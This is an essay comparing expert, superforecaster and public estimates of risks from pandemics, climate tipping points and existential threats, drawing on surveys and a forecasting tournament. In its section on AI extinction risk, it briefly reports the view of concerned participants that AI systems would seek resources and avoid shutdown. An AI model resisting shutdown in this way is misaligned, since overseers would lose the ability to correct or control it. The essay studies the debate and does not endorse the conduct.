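*The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 168 experts, mostly virologists and epidemiologists, for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. John Halstead, a philosopher making a documentary on the origin of COVID-19, suggested the survey after finding plenty of claims about what most experts thought but no data (Medical Brief). On average, the experts gave a 77% probability to natural spread from an animal and 21% to a research accident (Enserink, 2024, *Virologists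 and epidemiologists back natural origin for COVID-19, survey suggests*). About one in five thought an accident more likely than not.

In an Economist/YouGov poll in early 2023, about two-thirds of Americans said it was definitely or probably true that the virus came from a laboratory in China. Because the poll counted people who leaned towards a statement, its result is best compared with the one in five experts rather than with the average of 21%. The public share is still more than three times the expert share.

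Virologists have an interest in the answer, because a confirmed accident would damage their field. Generalist forecasters have much less at stake, and their estimate was close to the experts'. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports that more than 50 superforecasters, after long online discussions, put the probability of natural spread at 74%. This is some evidence that the experts' answer was not purely self-interested, though the forecasters had presumably read what virologists wrote. However, 78% of the surveyed experts did not know of DEFUSE, a 2018 grant proposal to engineer coronaviruses that is a major part of the case for an accident. Neither group had settled the matter. As Koblentz (2024), a biosecurity scholar, told a US Senate committee, the origin was still under debate more than four years after the pandemic began.

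### Forecasts from the spring of 2020

For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople, nearly all between 7 and 12 April 2020. They asked each respondent for four estimates about the situation at the end of the year, each with a range that the respondent thought was 75% likely to contain the true value.

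The table gives each group's median estimate, followed in brackets by the share of people whose range contained the outcome. In a well-calibrated group, that share would be about 75%. "Numerate laypeople" are those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

| Question | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) | 75,346 |
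| UK infections | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) | 4.55 |

Experts did better on every question, and their advantage remained after adjustment for age and gender. But even their ranges contained the true value less than half the time on average, and their median forecast of deaths was too low by a factor of 2.5.

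The experts' lead looks modest on deaths alone because laypeople made two large errors that partly cancelled out. The other rows show that laypeople greatly underestimated how many people would catch the virus and greatly overestimated the share of those infected who would die. Their median for deaths was too low by a factor of 3.8, and numerate laypeople did slightly better. Experts estimated both infections and the fatality rate much more accurately. Some of that advantage came from having read early estimates of the fatality rate, which is useful but not tacit knowledge.

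Recchia and colleagues recruited their experts on social media, and the sample included 65 statisticians but only 19 epidemiologists and one virologist. The four answers depend on each other, because the researchers worked out the number of infections from the number of deaths. All the respondents were forecasting the same pandemic, so hundreds of ranges that were too low are much weaker evidence than hundreds of separate failures would be. Asking for a best guess before the range may also have made the ranges narrower.

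Disease modellers were also overconfident, at least in March. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed modellers in the United States weekly from mid-February 2020 and took a simple average of their answers. On 16 and 17 March, 18 of them forecast the number of reported American cases. Their combined 80% range for 29 March was 10,500 to 81,500. The actual number was 139,061, more than the highest figure that 15 of the 18 had considered possible. Their forecast of deaths for the whole year was more accurate. It was centred on 195,000 with an upper limit of 1.2 million, and the eventual count was 379,705.

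A rare direct comparison between the modellers and generalist forecasters dates from early May. The modellers' median forecast for American deaths in 2020 was 256,000, with an 80% range of 118,000 to 1.2 million. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a median of 197,000 and a range of 120,000 to 460,000. Both ranges contained the outcome. The modellers' median was closer, but their probability was spread so widely that the two forecasts are about even on a rough logarithmic score. Recchia and colleagues also cite a study in which Metaculus forecasters apparently beat infectious disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions. They therefore claim only that experts beat untrained laypeople, not that they beat outsiders who practise forecasting.

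Later studies had similar results. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises two comparisons of people with computer models, one from Germany and Poland and one from Britain. People tended to do better than the models at forecasting COVID-19 cases and worse at forecasting deaths, and this held when the researchers counted only self-declared experts. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a British survey from March 2020, found that health workers underestimated the pandemic less than other people did.

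Disease experts sometimes overestimate too. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, only 37% of published forecasts came within 50% of the actual number of deaths, and those that missed were often too high. Four of seven "best case" scenarios predicted more deaths than occurred. Experts were too sure of themselves about both Ebola and COVID-19, but they erred in opposite directions, so raising or lowering all their estimates would not have fixed the problem.

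### Why the laboratory estimates have no score

Recchia and colleagues could grade their respondents after nine months, but nobody can do that for Lipsitch and Fouchier. Klotz's 30 laboratories would accumulate 300 laboratory-years in a decade. The chance of no pandemic in that time is 74% if the risk is 0.1% per laboratory-year, 97% if it is 0.01%, and practically 100% on Fouchier's figure. A decade without a pandemic from these laboratories would therefore favour Fouchier by at most 1.35 to 1, even though the estimates differ by a factor of 40 million. A confirmed laboratory accident in Wuhan would not refute his figure either, because he calculated it for one building in Rotterdam, but it would make it much harder to argue that the risk at other laboratories is no cause for concern.

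The individual steps in an estimate are easier to test than the final probability. Ritterson and Casagrande propose a national record of laboratory accidents and near misses, like the one American aviation set up after a crash near Washington in 1974. Weeks before that crash, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived, but the warning had not reached other airlines. Small laboratory errors happen often enough for their frequency to be measured. Regular blood tests could also reveal infections that nobody noticed, but many high-containment laboratories don't do them.

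## Climate tipping points

A climate tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small extra push moves part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet or an ocean current, into a different state. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, says the change is often abrupt, irreversible or both. Laboratory infections are common enough to count, but nobody has measured the collapse of a large part of the modern climate system, so people who estimate that risk depend on physical models, statistics and expert judgment.

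The most disputed candidate tipping point is the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), which carries warm, salty water north near the surface and cold water south at depth. A shutdown would sharply cool the North Atlantic region and shift tropical rainfall.

### How the circulation could shut down

The circulation partly sustains itself by carrying salt. As *Connecting complex and simplified models of tipping elements* explains, salty water flowing north cools until it is dense enough to sink. The water that replaces it brings more salt. The feedback can also run the other way:

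1. Rain or melting ice dilutes the surface water in the north.
2. Fresher water is less dense, so less of it sinks.
3. The circulation slows and brings less salt north.
4. The surface water becomes fresher still, and even less of it sinks.

The oceanographer Henry Stommel showed in 1961 that such a system can have both an "on" and an "off" state. In a simplified version of his model, let q be the strength of the circulation, with q = 1 if no fresh water is added. Temperature drives the flow and the salt difference s opposes it, so q = 1 − s. In a steady state, the current removes fresh water as fast as it arrives. With F for the supply of fresh water,

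F = q × s = q(1 − q)

Raising F from 0.21 to 0.24 lowers q from 0.7 to 0.6. Raising F by another 0.01 lowers q to 0.5, and above F = 0.25 no steady "on" state exists. Reducing F slightly would not restart the circulation, because the "off" state is also stable at those lower values. The real ocean is far more complicated, and the review *Atlantic overturning* says it is unclear whether the ocean can flip in this way.

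### Nordhaus's survey of economists and natural scientists

For *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), the economist William Nordhaus interviewed 19 experts about how much economic output the world would lose to global warming. Natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times higher than mainstream economists'. Steve Keen, an economist and hostile critic of Nordhaus, gives the average estimates for 3°C of warming by 2090 as 12.3% for natural scientists and 0.4% for economists from outside environmental economics in *The Appallingly Bad Neoclassical Economics of Climate Change* (2020).

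*Climate Change Policy* (Roughgarden and Schneider, 1999) published the individual answers and grouped the respondents differently. The table gives each group's average best guess.

| Group | Loss from 3°C by 2090 | Loss from 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Others, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |

With this grouping, the ratio at 3°C is about 9, so its size depends heavily on which economists one counts. The averages behind this famous disagreement between disciplines also rest on very few people. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) reports that Nordhaus interviewed only three climate scientists, one of whom refused to give figures. The natural scientists' averages match the answers of just two respondents, who expected losses of 21% and 5% at 3°C. The environmental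 economists' averages match the answers of three, who gave 16.3%, 1.9% and 1.5%.

It is not obvious who the insiders were, because climate scientists know more about what warming does to rainfall, crops and ecosystems, while economists know more about how businesses and households adapt. One respondent joked that each side knew equally little about the other's subject. The climate scientist who refused to answer marveled that economists were "willing to make quantitative estimates" from a single global temperature. Most of the economists did not specialize in environmental economics, so on this question they were closer to generalists than to insiders.

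The groups may also have meant different things by damage. Roughgarden and Schneider found that respondents who expected larger losses tended to place more of them outside the national accounts, in categories that might include the loss of a species. Nordhaus's early work had a narrower focus. Keen points out that in 1991 Nordhaus classed 87% of American output, including mining and most indoor work, as negligibly affected by climate change.

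The recommended carbon tax depended on whose estimates were counted. Nordhaus later used the survey to test his economic model, but dropped the three highest and three lowest answers. Roughgarden and Schneider note that this excluded the natural scientists, who were all among the pessimistic outliers. When Roughgarden and Schneider put the natural scientists' estimates into the same model, the recommended carbon tax was about six times as high as with Nordhaus's own estimate of damages.

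Later surveys chose economists with more relevant expertise. In 2015 the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University surveyed economists who had published on climate change in highly ranked journals. These economists expected unchecked warming to cost roughly 10% of GDP, according to Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed*. That estimate is much closer to those of Nordhaus's natural scientists than to those of his mainstream economists. In a larger survey, the Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) found wide agreement that the benefits of reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century would probably justify the cost. But only 738 of the 2,169 economists it invited took part, and economists worried about climate change may have been more likely to respond.

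Climate scientists are also pessimistic about how much warming there will be. In 2024 the *Guardian* approached 843 senior authors and editors of IPCC reports, and 77% of the 380 who replied expected at least 2.5°C. But future warming depends largely on politics and technology, and climate scientists are not necessarily insiders in either field.

### Probability ranges from 43 experts

*Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (Kriegler, Hall and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey of scientists about physical events rather than economic damage. Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 experts took part, and 43 of them gave probabilities. They considered five events: a near-shutdown of the AMOC, the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the dieback of at least half the Amazon rainforest, and a shift towards more persistent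 El Niño conditions in the Pacific. They judged whether warming up to 2200 would trigger each change, meaning start it or make it inevitable, even if it took much longer to finish.

Each expert gave a lower and an upper probability. One can read this range as a pair of betting prices. An expert who answers 0.1 to 0.6 would pay up to 10 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, would sell one for no less than 60 cents, and would not bet at prices in between. A range lets experts express concern without pretending to know an exact number.

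Kriegler and colleagues then averaged the lower probabilities for each event. In the strictest version, they let each expert's weight range from zero to twice an equal share and chose the weights that gave the lowest result. In effect, this averages the more sceptical half of the experts. They combined these averages with what the experts said about how one event would affect another, and calculated a lower bound for the probability that at least one of the five events would happen.

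| Warming above the level in 2000 | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, most sceptical weights |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2°C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2–4°C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Above 4°C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The published figures of 0.16 and 0.56 are therefore minimums, not best guesses. The upper bounds were almost all close to 1, so the experts ruled out very little. The chance of at least one event can also be much higher than the chance of any particular one. For example, if five independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 41%. The study measures warming from 2000, when the world was already about 0.6°C warmer than before industrialisation, so its "medium" warming starts at about 2.6°C above pre-industrial levels, the baseline that governments now use.

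The study by Kriegler and colleagues is poorly suited to comparing specialists on a system with other climate scientists, because respondents chose which systems to judge and were encouraged to stay within their own expertise. The averages use only "core experts", who were generally judging the system on which they had rated their own knowledge highest. The paper plots their ranges next to those of the others, but its main text does not test whether they were higher or lower. It does report that 38% of core experts' ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1, compared with a third of all ranges, so closer knowledge of a system apparently did not make people more certain about it.

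Kriegler and colleagues acknowledge that worried scientists may have been more likely to volunteer, and that asking about an event can make it seem more plausible. But the experts could answer zero, and they gave a lower probability of zero in 71% of cases for low warming, 33% for medium and 10% for high. Their probabilities were still often much higher than those in economic models of the time. In one such model, 2.5°C of warming had a 1.2% chance of destroying a quarter of world output. The comparison is loose because nobody knows how much output a tipping event would destroy.

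### The forecast of a mid-century collapse

The IPCC's 2021 report expressed "medium confidence" that the AMOC would not collapse abruptly before 2100. None of the latest climate models it reviewed showed such a collapse. Two years later, the physicist Peter Ditlevsen and the statistician Susanne Ditlevsen predicted a collapse around mid-century in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023).

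Their method does not simulate the ocean. It looks for a statistical sign called critical slowing down: as a system approaches a tipping point, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. Each month then resembles the previous one more closely, and the swings get larger. With α for the speed of recovery and σ for the strength of the random disturbances,

variance = σ² / 2α

The Ditlevsens assume that α shrinks in proportion to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold, as it does near a tipping point like the one in Stommel's model. When half the distance is gone, α has fallen by 29% and the variance has risen by 41%. If the system also approaches the threshold at a steady rate, one can extend the trend to the date when the distance reaches zero.

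Direct measurements of the AMOC began only in 2004, so the Ditlevsens used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020. They subtracted twice the global average change to remove the effect of general warming. In the best fit, the AMOC began approaching the threshold in 1924 and reaches it in 2065, with a 95% interval of 2037–2109. Press reports, such as beSpacific's *Gulf stream could collapse as early as 2025*, originally gave a range of 2025–2095. The Ditlevsens later found a coding error that had shifted their estimate by eight years, which they explain in the notes to their corrected code (2024). The journal published a correction in August 2025.

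Their choice of temperature index affects the result far more than the coding error does. Subtracting the global average once instead of twice moves the estimated date to 2123, with an interval of 2075–2288. They preferred subtracting it twice because that best matched another estimate of the circulation for 1957–2004. Subtracting it three times gives 2068, so the result is sensitive mainly to subtracting less. In a later conference abstract, *Fingerprinting the AMOC and predicting a collapse*, they reply that several other indices also show warning signs. This supports their result, but the indices could share a flaw.

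In 2024 the climate scientist Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues published the most direct rebuttal, arguing that the uncertainties are too large to predict a tipping date. They objected to extending a past trend under assumed dynamics, to using one temperature index to represent the whole circulation, and to the quality of the early data. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, and data sets fill the gaps with estimates, so changes in coverage can look like changes in the ocean. Ben-Yami and colleagues got collapse dates from 2050 to 8065 using different data sets and indices.

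Other work also suggests caution about the warning signs. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) discusses alternative explanations for them. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014) pushed a climate model to collapse and found the signs up to 250 years ahead, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. The Ditlevsens had 150 years of proxy data. Even the direct record may be too short to show a simple decline. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic*, a review, cites an estimate that this takes 29 to 67 years of measurements.

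The Ditlevsens' 95% interval accounts for random variation if their model is roughly right, but not for the chance that the model is wrong, which they acknowledge would widen the uncertainty. The correction that Ord and colleagues proposed for flawed arguments also applies here, but it lowers the estimate instead of raising it. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being sound, and the chance of a collapse by 2100 is 96% if it is and 5% if it isn't. The overall chance is then about 23%, which is still a serious risk for a reader who rejects the date and doubts most of the method.

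### What newer models show

In October 2024, 44 climate scientists, including the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf, warned the Nordic Council of Ministers in an open letter that governments had greatly underestimated the risk of a major change in the Atlantic circulation. They also pointed out that the IPCC's "medium confidence" that the circulation will not collapse this century leaves room for a collapse. The IPCC's confidence levels describe how strong and consistent the evidence is and do not correspond to fixed probabilities, so a minister could reasonably have read the phrase as either reassurance or a warning.

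Some modelling supports the letter. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse by adding fresh water to a complex climate model, and used the simulation to identify a physical warning sign in the salt balance of the South Atlantic. They concluded that the real circulation is on course to tip, though they gave no date in their summary. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) reports a more detailed ocean simulation in which the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites show a slower northward drift in the real Gulf Stream since 1993. Because the researchers imposed the fresh water in both experiments, the results are better evidence of what a collapse would look like than of when one might happen.

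Drijfhout and Rahmstorf (2025) looked beyond the usual end date of 2100 and found that the northern part of the circulation later shuts down in some climate models. They too had to publish a correction, because the likelihoods in their closing paragraph did not match those in their results.

Other studies from the same two years are more reassuring. Jonathan Baker and colleagues (2025) examined 34 climate models under extreme warming or extreme additions of fresh water. The circulation weakened but did not stop completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues (2026) tested the common criticism that the IPCC's models leave out meltwater from Greenland. They ran one climate model to 2300 under very high emissions, with and without a large but plausible amount of meltwater.

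By the end of the run, the circulation had gradually weakened to 7.5 sverdrups (million cubic metres of water per second) without the meltwater and about 3.5 with it. When Mehling and colleagues lowered carbon dioxide to its 2015 level and switched off the meltwater, the circulation recovered to around 20 sverdrups, measured farther north, within 50 years of carbon dioxide reaching that level. They therefore found no tipping point on the timescale they studied. Yet the circulation had nearly met a common definition of collapse, the loss of 80% of its original strength. Two people using this simulation could give very different answers if one were asked for the probability of "collapse" and the other for the probability of "tipping".

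Researchers also disagree about whether the AMOC has already weakened. The Gulf Stream drift is indirect evidence that it has, but a September 2026 paper, *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre*, argues that it has not. Nearly everyone in this dispute studies the climate for a living, so it is mostly a disagreement among insiders about which kind of evidence to trust. Statistical extrapolation does not require a detailed ocean model but assumes the shape of the tipping point, whereas climate models represent much more of the physics but may simulate a circulation that is too stable.

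### Do climate scientists err "on the side of least drama"?

In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and scepticism, and one who predicts something dramatic risks a reputation for alarmism. The climate scientist James Hansen had made a similar argument about sea-level rise in 2007, calling the habit "scientific reticence". If they are right, the insiders' published estimates are too low because scientists are wary of dramatic claims, whereas estimates at NASA and the banks were too low because people were protecting a programme or a product.

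Kriegler and colleagues' best example is ice sheets. They note that the IPCC's 2007 report discussed rapid ice flow but left it out of its model-based conclusions about Greenland, although data already showed glaciers speeding up. Omitting a process because nobody can model it is a defensible scientific choice, but it has a similar effect to assigning the process a value of zero. TEPCO's engineers had a similar problem, since a risk calculation that omits the largest wave makes the risk look low.

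The reply is that scientists can be rewarded for alarm too. A striking forecast attracts press coverage, citations and perhaps funding, while a later correction attracts little attention. The phrase "as early as 2025" made headlines around the world. The IPCC has also overstated a risk, wrongly stating in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues argue in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2025) that the label "tipping points" conveys urgency without giving people a useful basis for action.

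Brysse and colleagues selected their examples, so those examples cannot show how common reticence is. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) made a more complete check for temperature, comparing 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with observed warming. Ten matched, and 14 did after the researchers adjusted for differences between the projected and actual levels of emissions and other climate drivers. This is good evidence against a general tendency to underestimate warming, but it does not show whether scientists understate rare and poorly understood events.

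Both biases could exist at once, because they affect different publications. Journals and reporters favour striking results, while an IPCC report contains only what a large group of authors can agree on. We would therefore expect individual papers to be more alarming than official assessments, even if the true risk were somewhere in between. Confidential surveys partly avoid both pressures. The anonymous experts in Kriegler's survey gave substantial probabilities to several tipping events when the IPCC did not consider abrupt changes likely this century. But their estimates covered changes set in motion as late as 2200, so the difference may not be due to reticence.

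## The 2022 tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It asked superforecasters and experts the same questions about threats to human survival, with the same definitions and deadlines, and offered them money to persuade each other. Williams counts 169 participants, including 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

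The two groups still disagreed. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert gave a 20% probability of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% probability of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, explained its design in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other. In the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants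 also wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts.

Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, which had deadlines of 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions. The organisers spent about six months on the definitions.

For the short-run questions, the organisers set money aside to reward accuracy in 2024 and 2030 under a proper scoring rule. Because accuracy is hard to reward when the answer arrives in 2100, they paid participants on the long-run questions for correctly predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would answer. Karger and colleagues had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that resolved soon afterwards. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers were about as accurate as people paid for being right, and both groups did better than people with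 no incentive. Tournament participants also voted for the teammates whose comments had helped them most, and the winners received cash prizes.

The published medians mostly come from a separate question, which simply asked people what they believed and paid them nothing for the answer.

The tournament's "experts" were a broad group that included both people who work on the technologies and specialists in risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, lists well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk in general. One participant, Peter McCluskey, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he may have encountered only some of the others.

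### AI and nuclear war have almost the same ratio

The table gives the medians for 2100. For a single cause, "experts" are those who specialise in it.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Difference (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
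| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7.4 |

In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, as the institute reported. But the ratio between the groups' extinction estimates is nearly the same for both risks. The percentage-point gap on nuclear war is small only because both groups' estimates are low.

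Which measure matters depends on the decision. A cost-benefit analysis multiplies the probability by the harm, so an eightfold disagreement about the risk becomes an eightfold disagreement about the benefit of reducing it. A government that wants to keep a risk below 5% cares more about the absolute level. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for biological catastrophes but notes that they may be wrong. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that many of Clancy's results depend on which group's forecasts one uses.

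The similar ratios also limit how much an explanation specific to AI can account for. The ratio is almost the same for nuclear weapons, which have been around since 1945, so a failure by superforecasters to keep up with a fast-moving technology may explain only part of the gap on AI. This is tentative, because Karger puts the number of nuclear experts at only about ten.

Experts put the probability of extinction from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid impact, at 0.004%, and superforecasters gave virtually the same figure. Karger takes this agreement as evidence that experts don't simply exaggerate every small probability. The record of asteroid impacts goes back millions of years, so both groups could start from a base rate. But the organisers had recruited experts on AI, pathogens, nuclear war and climate, so few of them probably had a professional interest in asteroids. The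 agreement therefore can't show whether people exaggerate the risks they study.

Medians also don't show how much people disagreed within each group. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction by AI was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

### Four months of argument changed few minds

The two groups' forecasts converged most on AI. Before any discussion, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points had fallen by about half, but the experts' median was still 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger warned against reading much into the change, because participants were also following the news and the significance test treats their forecasts as independent, even though they had been talking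 to each other for months.

Dropouts make the change harder to interpret. About 51% of experts left before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the experts' median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Karger doubts that this distorted the final figures much, since the people who stayed barely changed their forecasts.

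Karger, who read the conversations as they happened, found some excellent and compared others to two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. In one type of exchange, an expert cited the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that these were just one philosopher's opinions. One participant recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the details of the original forecast had been forgotten, and that most teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames.

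Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another explanation, which is that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views and did so more freely on questions that would not be resolved soon. In support, they found that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These participants also overestimated how high other people's long-range AI forecasts would be.

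The first finding has an innocent explanation. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only when it far exceeds human abilities should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. The second is harder to explain innocently, though it may reflect who people spend time with more than wishful reasoning. McCluskey admitted that he had spent so long on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent advances were hype.

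In general, participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Their accuracy is a reason to trust their judgment of what other people think, but a weaker reason to trust their forecasts of extinction, because the other participants could all be wrong.

### Worried about everything

People who gave a high probability of catastrophe from AI also tended to give high probabilities for pathogens and nuclear war. A general belief about how fragile the world is would produce this pattern, while specialist knowledge of one field would not obviously do so. Karger points out that the risks themselves could also be linked, for example if better AI helps people make dangerous pathogens, in which case the same person should worry about both.

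Involvement in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and treats existential risk as a priority, is another possible explanation. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But its influence can't easily account for the nuclear gap. Ord, one of its best-known members, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the next century at 0.1%. The tournament's nuclear experts gave 0.55% for extinction alone, which should be less likely than an existential catastrophe.

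Recruitment may have skewed both groups, sometimes in unexpected directions. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the risks were not real and the experts were wrong. The most worried experts may also have stayed away, preferring to spend their time reducing the risks. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample, recruited partly through professional networks, and does not claim that they represent their fields.

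### When the public answered in odds

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction by AI was 2%. Both figures fall between the experts' and the superforecasters', and Karger wondered at first whether the researchers had learned anything from asking the specialists.

The researchers then surveyed the same sample again in a different format. They first showed respondents some known probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI. These answers are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the percentages from the first survey.

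The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. The examples did matter, because when the researchers removed the least likely ones, several respondents picked the lowest probability still on the list. For them "1 in 30 million" probably meant little more than "very unlikely". But "2%" may also mean little more than that, since it is close to the bottom of a scale of whole percentages.

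The format may also have contributed. Dickson, Espa and colleagues (2024), in *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates*, describe a known bias in which people perceive "1 in 200" as a higher risk than the same probability written as a percentage. Someone who wants to convey that a risk is tiny would then choose a larger X in "1 in X". The effect is in the right direction, but it seems far too weak to produce a factor of 600,000 unless the examples also contributed.

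Examples can also improve an answer. During the interview, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting in the United States was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the right answer was about 1 in 50,000. This is only one guess, but it shows that examples need not simply anchor people on a small number.

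When Karger discussed the experiment in 2024, the institute had not repeated it with superforecasters or experts. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts already had views on these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Even one-thousandth of the effect would be a factor of 600, far more than the eightfold gap between the groups. But both groups answered in percentages, so the format can explain the gap only if it affected one group more than the other. The experiment is a better reason to doubt the level of both groups' estimates than to think the format caused the gap.

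### The 2023 follow-up with 22 people

Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues had already tested this in April and May 2023, with a smaller group and a single topic.

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Because both groups were chosen for their disagreement, the gap between them does not show how much experts and superforecasters usually disagree.

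The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on an online forum, questioned outside AI specialists, and had to summarise each other's views in one-to-one video calls.

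| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

At the end, every sceptic still gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only one of the six cited a better understanding of an argument about extinction, which concerned how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

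### Each side thought the other needed a long chain of events

The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time for AI to cause extinction. They thought killing everyone would be hard, even for an AI that killed a great many people. They said nobody had shown that AI systems would have that goal, and that humans would probably notice the danger and respond. They also distrusted theoretical arguments without real examples.

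The concerned participants thought many things had to go right for humanity to survive. Developers would have to solve the technical problem of giving AI the intended goals, and companies and governments would have to resist strong incentives to hurry. These participants also expected AI systems with very different goals to seek resources and avoid shutdown, because both are useful for almost any goal.

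A forecaster's estimate depends heavily on whether they start with the steps that lead to catastrophe or the safeguards that prevent it. If a catastrophe requires six independent steps, each with a 50% chance, its probability is 1.6%. If survival requires six independent safeguards to hold, each with a 90% chance, the probability of a catastrophe is 47%. Neither set of inputs sounds extreme, so two careful people can reach estimates that differ by a factor of 30 without disagreeing about any particular fact.

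Rosenberg and colleagues asked each group to summarise the other's best arguments. The summaries were mostly good, and the researchers concluded that misunderstanding was not the main problem. However, the sceptics left out the claim that the concerned group had listed first, that survival needs many things to go right. The sceptics may therefore have understood the individual arguments better than how they fitted together.

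### Which near-term evidence would matter?

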